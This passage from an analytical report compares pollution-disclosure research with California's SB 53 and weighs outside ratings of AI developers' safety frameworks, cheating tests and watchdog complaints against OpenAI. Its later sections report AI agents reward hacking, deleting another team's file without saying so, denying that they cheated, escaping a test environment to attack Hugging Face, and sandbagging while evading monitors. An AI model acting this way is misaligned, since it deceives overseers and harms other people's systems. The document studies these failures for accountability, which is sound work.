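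The comparison between counties is more modest and easier to believe. Counties that fail national air-quality standards must impose much stricter controls on ordinary pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. The government designates these counties without considering toxic releases. Refineries there released 2.6 pounds less of toxic chemicals per barrel of daily capacity than refineries in other counties, a difference of about 30 per cent of the average, even though the controls were aimed at other pollutants. Disclosure cannot explain that difference, because refineries in both kinds of county reported to the inventory.

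Bui concludes that disclosure contributed to the decline, most probably because state and local governments used the data to regulate toxic releases more strictly. On this view, publicity helped reduce pollution by giving officials a reason to act.

Bui and Helgeson's study of circuit-board makers offers more support for disclosure. Reported releases in that industry fell by more than 96 per cent between 1988 and 2003, partly because dirty plants closed as production moved to Asia. But the 24 plants that reported in every year still cut their releases by 83 per cent. Ordinary regulation again had a large effect. Bui and Helgeson estimate that releases would have been 125 to 245 per cent higher without the stricter air rules in counties that failed the national standards.

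Yet plants under the lighter air rules made the larger cuts. In 1990 their average releases were more than six times those of plants under the strict rules. By 2003 their releases had fallen by 97 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at the strictly regulated plants, and the gap had closed. Stricter local air rules can't explain why plants improved faster where those rules did not apply. Dirtier plants had more cheap improvements available, but they still needed a reason to make them, which the inventory may have provided.

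State targets also worked in this industry, although states generally set no penalty for missing them. Bui and Helgeson ranked the plants in each state by their releases. In states with no extra rules, each plant released about 2,000 pounds more than the next one down the ranking. In states with targets, the gap was 325 pounds. Companies apparently did not want to stand out as much dirtier than the others. They may also have feared that a state would impose compulsory rules if its target was not met.

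### Canada's inventory

Canada set up its own version, the National Pollutant Release Inventory, in 1993. Harrison and Antweiler examined its first six years, covering about 2,300 facilities. On-site releases fell by 30 per cent between 1993 and 1998, which initially looked like another success.

Among facilities that reported in both 1993 and 1998, just ten accounted for 73 per cent of the reduction. One of them, a Quebec factory owned by the pigment maker Kronos Canada, accounted for about half. Kronos changed its process after the federal and provincial governments took enforcement action against it in the early 1990s. Many of the other large reductions came from pulp and paper mills, the only industry to face new national discharge regulations during the period.

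When Harrison and Antweiler then removed Kronos and the pulp and paper industry from the figures, the 30 per cent fall became a 7 per cent rise among the remaining facilities.

Removing the biggest improvers from a total always makes the rest look worse, so the choice of what to remove matters. Harrison and Antweiler removed a factory and an industry that they knew had come under new regulatory pressure. That is a reasonable test, though some of the mills might have cut their releases anyway. The 7 per cent rise elsewhere shows that the national decline, which looked like evidence for publicity, came from places where regulators had intervened. Disclosure may still have had an effect, because releases might have risen further without it. *Incentives for pollution abatement*, their 2003 article, attributes the vast majority of the reductions to direct regulation of a relatively small number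 of polluters.

Some of the remaining facilities did respond to the publicity. Larger plants, and those with more pollution per employee, made bigger cuts even where federal toxics rules did not apply to them. Public pressure probably fell on those plants first, but they would also have attracted provincial regulators and had the most to save by wasting less. Customers seem to have had little influence. In *Toxic release inventories and green consumerism* (2003), the same two researchers tested whether companies that sell to the public cut their emissions more, and found a statistically significant but very small effect.

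Measuring pollution by weight also hid a shift towards more dangerous chemicals. When Harrison and Antweiler weighted each release by its long-term toxicity to people, the 30 per cent fall for all facilities became a 9 per cent rise. Waste sent elsewhere for disposal had barely changed in weight, but its toxicity-weighted total more than tripled. The toxicity weights are rough and do not account for how many people a chemical reaches, so these figures do not measure harm to health. They do show how a company could move down a list ranked by tonnes without becoming any safer.

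### How much disclosure did alone

No study has measured how much of the American decline disclosure caused, and none is likely to, because records from before 1987 are missing. A better-designed study of a different disclosure law gives some idea of what publicity can do. In 2013 Britain began to require listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared the change in those companies' emissions with the change at similar European companies outside the mandate. They estimated that disclosure reduced emissions by about 8 per cent. The figure may not transfer to American factories, because the study covered carbon rather than toxic chemicals and included only listed British companies. Still, the effect is real, though far smaller than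 the 45 per cent that admirers of the inventory liked to quote.

In the United States, disclosure alone probably led to a similarly modest reduction in pollution, concentrated among the dirtiest plants and the cheapest improvements. The best American evidence for a larger effect comes from circuit-board plants under light air rules. Evidence from the refineries and the Canadian factories suggests a smaller effect, and those studies can identify particular regulations that applied to the plants that improved.

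Much of the inventory's remaining influence seems to have come through officials who read the same figures as the public. Harrison and Antweiler cite a study which found that inspectors visited plants with larger reported releases more often, although they may have been watching those plants already. They also review several American studies in which strict state regulation was one of the best predictors of falling releases. One dissenting study found no link between falling releases and the size of state environmental budgets and concluded that regulation was redundant, but a budget is a poor measure of how strictly a state regulates.

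Researchers disagree about whether regulators had to act or could just threaten to. In the United States, targets without penalties were enough to get the circuit-board makers to cut pollution. In Canada, Harrison and Antweiler studied plants releasing chemicals that the federal government had declared toxic but not yet regulated. Those plants did much less to reduce their releases than comparable plants that already faced regulation. Canadian regulators have traditionally preferred negotiation to lawsuits, so companies there may have had less reason to take a threat seriously.

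American plants had more reason to expect that a high pollution figure would lead to an inspection, a stricter permit or a new state law. SB 53 gives officials no permit to tighten if a frontier AI developer publishes a weak safety framework, so bad publicity would lack much of the regulatory support it had in the case of pollution.

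## How do outside groups grade AI safety plans, and how reliable are the grades?

Outside groups rate AI developers' safety plans by reading them and giving each developer a score or grade against a fixed list of criteria. They have to turn the text into scores because safety frameworks contain no figure comparable to the pounds of pollution that chemical plants reported, which newspapers could use to rank the plants.

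Two non-profits publish especially detailed ratings that cover AI companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. SaferAI, which specialises in risk management, scored only the framework documents.

### The Future of Life Institute's report card

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators, which are topics on which the institute's staff gather evidence about each company, grouped into six domains:

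- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and how far outsiders take part in them
- Current harms (9): scores on public safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use
- Safety frameworks (4): how the framework identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
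- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary pledges it has joined and how it lobbies

The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as internal whistleblowing rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

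A company can be criticized for a frank answer. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it admitted that the testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of broad internal use before it begins. Companies that disclosed nothing about this timing avoided that criticism, though they may have lost marks elsewhere for their silence.

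Seven reviewers then read the evidence. Six are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. In each domain within their expertise, reviewers give every company one letter grade and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute turns the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

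| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety-framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

A company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. In the Winter 2025 edition OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade. Small changes in reviewers' grades can move a score that far. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a C+, the domain average would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would raise OpenAI back to a C+. The institute's report is inconsistent about the 2.28, listing it as a C in the table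 and a C+ in the text.

Other companies are about as close to a grade boundary. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. A headline about a company moving up or down a grade may therefore reflect almost no change in its score, so the decimal score is the better figure to follow.

The overall grade is also a fairly weak measure of a company's plan, since the framework domain makes up only a sixth of the grade. Meta's framework got a C-, but the company's record on current harms and its lack of a strategy for existential safety lowered its overall grade to a D+.

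Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They complained that few companies quantify their thresholds, that it is often unclear who has the power to stop a release, and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- because they have dedicated safety teams.

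### SaferAI's 780 scores

SaferAI's researchers graded the plans in much finer detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and advice on how to improve it.

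A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It scores 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it deals with the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100 if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than vague ones ("we may consider").

One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A framework must state this explicitly for every type of risk it covers, but may do so in words, such as by describing a scenario. Meta's framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company must try to prevent in each category, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale online fraud. The researchers gave Meta 75 per cent, the highest of the twelve. xAI got 50 per cent because it set a limit for deliberate misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but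 none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for mentioning a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining what that meant.

Meta did far worse on the next criterion, which covers whether a company states how likely a harm may be as well as how bad. It scored 10 per cent for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on measuring risk, and no company scored higher. Meta also did not explain how it had arrived at its risk tolerance. Its combined score for risk tolerance was 22 per cent.

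Meta scored 27 per cent under the same procedure for the whole of "risk analysis and evaluation", a dimension that also covers danger thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues averaged this with Meta's scores of 23 per cent for identifying risks, 20 for treating them and 15 for governance to get an overall score of 21 per cent.

A stricter reader could dispute Meta's score of 75. Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent but doesn't state how large a chance of them it would accept, which is what a tolerance usually means. If the score fell to 50 and the criterion carried an average weight, Meta's overall score would drop by about 0.4 of a percentage point. That would hardly matter when comparing Anthropic, on 34 per cent, with Cohere, on 8. But Meta is only one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so three such changes could reverse their order.

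Anthropic scored highest, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent and the Emirati company G42 at 24 per cent. The median score was 18 per cent. Most companies did reasonably well at describing how they decide whether to release a model. Almost none committed to looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

These percentages are low, but the researchers deliberately set a standard that they did not expect any company to meet yet. It may be fairer to compare companies with what others already do, so the researchers also calculated the total for a hypothetical company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion. That company would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median.

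The 51 per cent is probably too low. The study gives the imaginary company 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as OpenAI. That can be right only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, but several did. For example, OpenAI scored 10 per cent and G42 scored 90 per cent for stating how well a company must protect a dangerous model from theft. If this is an error, correcting it would strengthen the study's argument that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

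### Do the two ratings agree?

Five companies with a published framework appear in both ratings. The institute's reviewers ranked their frameworks in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind. If the two orders were unrelated, a match at least this close would happen about one time in 24.

The ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence about the frameworks. The institute's reviewers chose their own grades, but they had SaferAI's material in front of them. Their agreement with SaferAI shows that a second group of experts found its reading of the documents plausible. It is much weaker evidence that experts starting from scratch would produce the same ranking.

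AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of company practices and is a more independent check. It gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating measures. Meta's framework contains more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's is full of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind will score better on a rating that also counts research and detailed model reports.

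The two groups' grades differ even where they rank developers in a similar order. Anthropic's framework gets a B- from the institute and 34 per cent from SaferAI. Part of the gap comes from the groups' different standards, but they also read different versions of the framework. SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The institute's reviewers saw the replacement and criticised it for weakening a pause commitment.

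Neither rating gives much reason to trust small differences in score, but both support a rough division, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI on document quality.

### Weights and judgement

Any rating with many criteria needs a rule for combining them, and no rule is obviously correct. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight. Anthropic leads on treating risks and on governance, while OpenAI leads on identifying and analysing risks. If governance counted for 15 per cent of the total instead of 25, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first with 33.0 to Anthropic's 32.3. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on governance alone, because their scores on the other three dimensions add up to the same total.

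The institute's ranking is more stable at the top. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their places if the institute dropped the information-sharing domain. But its reviewers have more freedom than SaferAI's researchers, and they don't always use it consistently. Six of the nine companies have sought military work, yet reviewers explicitly counted this against only Anthropic. Some reviewers found too little evidence to judge how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers. Others noted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favour, though there may be no reports only because nobody has investigated.

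Outsiders cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Six Cs and one F average about the same as seven C-minuses, but the average would deserve less confidence in the first case.

SaferAI is more open, since anyone can read the reasons for its scores and dispute them. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process makes the final scores consistent across companies, but it does not show how much people's scores would differ if they graded the same framework separately.

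### The raters' own positions

The institute grades companies partly on whether they support its political aims. One information-sharing indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another covers the company's stance on safety regulation, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. A third records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

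Some reviewers have strong opinions too. In a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's results, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Revanur's group campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but such reviewers can still have firm views about the industry.

These views are public, and a reviewer who thinks every developer is reckless will probably give them all lower grades. That would change the grades more than the companies' ranking. The policy indicators are a bigger problem for the ranking, because companies score higher on them for supporting regulation, whatever their safety engineers do. A reader interested only in a company's safety plan can avoid most of these problems by using the framework grade instead of the overall one.

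SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check G42's scores for favouritism against the published reasoning. The ranking may also have an innocent explanation, since a company that takes advice from a group's experts will naturally produce the kind of document they like. But other companies could hire similar advisers and improve their scores without making their models any safer.

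### Grading what companies write

Both groups depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that they may underrate a company with good practices but a short document, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but breaks them. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual system card.

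Even a company that keeps every promise could have a poor plan. SaferAI mostly grades whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A developer could score well for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that a model would cause a disaster before reaching it. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

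Even so, grading the wording of safety plans has some value. SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little, and a rating that rewards "we will" over "we may" works against that incentive.

That pressure works best when graders read the legally enforceable document. Anthropic's voluntary policy received the highest score in SaferAI's study. The researchers graded it instead of the company's Frontier Compliance Framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

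### Measuring what the models do

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan released its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 tests that the company's researchers run on AI models. It does not assess the safety frameworks. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to satisfy the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios set in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

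Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

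Small differences between models' scores call for as much caution as small differences between ratings of plans. A model's score is its average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and behaved perfectly in the rest would score 4 per cent. Anthropic's two newest models scored 4.1 per cent, and their whole gap with GPT-6.2 Astra could come from a single scenario.

Deciding what counts as cheating is also hard. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants a known loophole in each task so that software can detect whether the agent used it.

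Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This protects the results but makes them harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan also sells security testing and safeguards for AI systems, so it benefits commercially from worrying results. A note on its site from 2 December adds a credit for Meta to the cheating test, which suggests that at least one developer contributed to it.

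Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science and independence of outside testing. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators who work inside AI companies have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Gray Swan's tracker is a different kind of evaluation, but any firm that sells its services to the developers it ranks would find the same standard difficult to meet.

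The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, has also measured cheating, with a different result. In July 2026 it published tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises, in which a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. All five sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the web for the answer or attacking systems outside the exercise. One wrote code to reach an internet service beyond the institute's network and set off a security alert.

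According to 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, OpenAI's models tried to cheat in between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's in 7.8 and 9.1 per cent. Gray Swan's tests put the two companies in the opposite order. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the newer models that Gray Swan tested, or its models may be more likely to cheat on hacking exercises than on office work. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

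### Do better plans go with better behaviour?

Four developers appear in both ratings of plans and have published results on Gray Swan's cheating test.

| Developer | Institute's framework grade | SaferAI score | Share of runs in which its models cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
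| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | D | 16% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Companies with better safety plans generally have more honest agents. The two with the best plans rank highest on honesty, and xAI does badly on everything. Nvidia, whose framework also scored 16 per cent, and Z.ai, which has no framework, fit the pattern too.

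Four companies are too few to show that good plans cause good behaviour. A simpler explanation is that a developer with a large safety team has enough staff both to write a careful framework and to train its models not to cheat. Google's results also count against a strong link between plans and behaviour, because its best and worst models differ by more than 50 percentage points even though the company has a single framework grade.

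The cheating test is only loosely connected to the plans, which deal with catastrophes rather than deleted files. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that the files matter because a model that cheats this way may also cheat when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in August that supports this argument, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

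Gray Swan's weapons tests come closer to measuring what companies promise in their frameworks. They measure how often a single attempt to trick a model gets past its safeguards and obtains help with a chemical or biological weapon. The success rates were 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI also has the better-rated plan of the two companies, but this comparison covers only one model from each, and a framework's safeguards include measures that these tests don't cover, such as security against theft.

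A good grade also did not rule out a serious failure. OpenAI's framework came second in both ratings, but in July 2026, a few weeks after the institute's reviewers had received their evidence, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

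## How do watchdogs check whether developers follow their own plans?

Ratings mostly measure what developers promise. To check whether developers keep those promises, watchdogs compare each developer's safety framework with what it publishes about each new model, especially the system card. The Midas Project, a non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, does this for the major AI companies. It runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to their safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises the main findings.

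Companies revise their frameworks often, so a watchdog first needs dated copies of each version to judge a model by the one in force when the model came out. It then looks for if-then promises, such as a promise to add a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain level of ability. When the company releases a model, the watchdog searches the system card for signs that the model reached that level and that the company added the safeguard.

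Much of a typical framework cannot be checked in this way. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to" seek independent expert opinions, and that outsiders will test some models "when available and feasible". It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break either promise. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed which actions the document demands, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in their title. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because several of the framework's clauses use the word "require". An early test of SB 53 depended on one of these clauses.

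### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the rating but applied it as a precaution, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule out a High level of ability.

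Under the framework, a High rating for cybersecurity brings four requirements.

| What the framework requires | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet its High standard | Access controls, monitoring and other general protections for the model's weights |
| Safeguards against misuse before release | Training to refuse harmful requests, an automated monitor of conversations, action against abusive accounts, and identity checks for some users |
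| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI itself did not consider adequate |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | Free security tools for some open-source projects, and a programme that gives defenders fuller access |

Within a week of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

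OpenAI had already published most of the relevant facts. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only by reviewing the model's activity afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which its framework requires it to show that its safeguards are good enough. The two sides agree about what OpenAI did, so their dispute is over what the clause required.

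The requirement applies to large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI, not to its release to customers, although the public argument often conflated the two. OpenAI did not say how many of its staff used the model, but it described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, so internal use was probably large enough for the requirement to apply.

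OpenAI's defence, given in a note in the system card, was that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only where High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

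The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, but in a different column of the table. In the risks column, OpenAI explains that a highly autonomous model that could get around the company's technical restrictions might undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy.

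There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's reading, but other parts of the framework count against it. Autonomous models pose the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards obviously address, and a model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to carry out sabotage. However, a separate table covers long-range autonomy and proposes a misalignment safeguards report for models rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add very little.

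OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make in a Safeguards Report to show that a model is safe. It used this argument to explain why it did not need adequate safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could have written the report and argued there that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three read the clause after the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, is more useful evidence because it came ten months earlier. It describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

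Even if autonomy was a condition, OpenAI had only weak evidence that the model lacked it. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, together with the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The other results in the system card are mixed:

- Irregular, an outside security company, ran a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.
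- OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found strong sabotage skills and noted that these might weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do.

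OpenAI's defence was an argument of that last kind. The company was also inconsistently cautious. It rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but left out a safeguard because it had no evidence of autonomy.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about what the clause means. OpenAI could have amended the clause before the release, as SB 53 allows, but instead it announced a narrower meaning in the system card of the first model the clause applied to. This doesn't mean the model was dangerous, since OpenAI's monitoring and Apollo's tests both suggested that it rarely tried to deceive anyone.

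### From the complaint to the Hugging Face attack

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

The autonomy defence became much harder to use in July 2026, when two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models worked on their own for days, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). Johnston said the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The safeguards should have been in place under OpenAI's own reading of the clause.

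Calvin and Johnston also thought that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought the company might have one defense, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have included the most serious kind. However, the other half of the definition, which covers new kinds of attack, does not mention severity. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead.

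On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring everything its Astra model did as an agent, including during training and testing. It said its security staff would respond to alarms by reviewing and interrupting risky activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

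OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This explanation still mentions both conditions. OpenAI had added the type of safeguard that the Midas Project found missing in February, but only after an attack on another company, and without accepting the group's reading of the clause.

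### The risk tiers OpenAI didn't publish

The Midas Project's next allegation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document from May 2026 that divides risks into four categories and sets out numbered risk tiers. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released three models without saying which tiers they had reached: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group counted these as three violations, which could cost OpenAI up to $3 million in penalties.

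SB 53 clearly applies to this document, so the question is whether OpenAI ever promised in it to publish the tiers. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI makes four relevant statements:

- It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It currently estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control.
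- It reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

OpenAI never explicitly says that the public will see a tier for each model. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every model a tier from one to three in all four categories, but the framework sets no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could have used the tiers privately, or decided that using them was not "practicable", without outright violating any of the four statements.

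A reader can work out some of the missing tiers because OpenAI still rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and reused several of the definitions.

| Category in the new framework | Numbered tiers | Nearest rating in the older framework | Tier a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High is close to tier 2, Critical to tier 3 | Tier 2 for GPT-5.6, tier 3 for GPT-6 Astra |
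| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | For biology and chemistry, High is close to tier 2, Critical to tier 3 | Tier 2 for GPT-5.6 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three | None for the category as a whole | None |

The missing label makes little practical difference in the first two categories, but it does matter for loss of control. The older framework rates a model's ability to speed up AI research, which is part of that risk, but does not rate whether people could still direct the model or shut it down.

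OpenAI reported that when its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In the new framework, tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra seems close to that level, but OpenAI did not assign it a tier, which would have shown whether the company judged "sometimes" to amount to "reliably".

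The complaint is therefore weak on cyberattacks and biological weapons but fairly strong on loss of control. OpenAI says it estimates this risk and publishes details of its assessments, and SB 53 also requires a public summary of the results. Test findings with no overall conclusion make a thin summary. OpenAI's best defense is that the framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so the company may not have had a settled scale to apply.

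Publishing the tiers would also be of limited help to watchdogs, because the newer framework does not link them to particular safeguards. The February complaint was possible because the older framework did so for a High rating. The newer one says only that OpenAI will tailor its safeguards to the model and reduce risk to an acceptable level. If OpenAI had announced that Astra was in tier 2 for loss of control, nobody could have shown that a required safeguard was missing.

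OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. By 29 September it had logged four changes to the Astra system card since the allegation, including a correction to its scores on a health test, but had not added any tiers. California's November lawsuit was over the Hugging Face attack.

### xAI's honesty limit and Google's Deep Think

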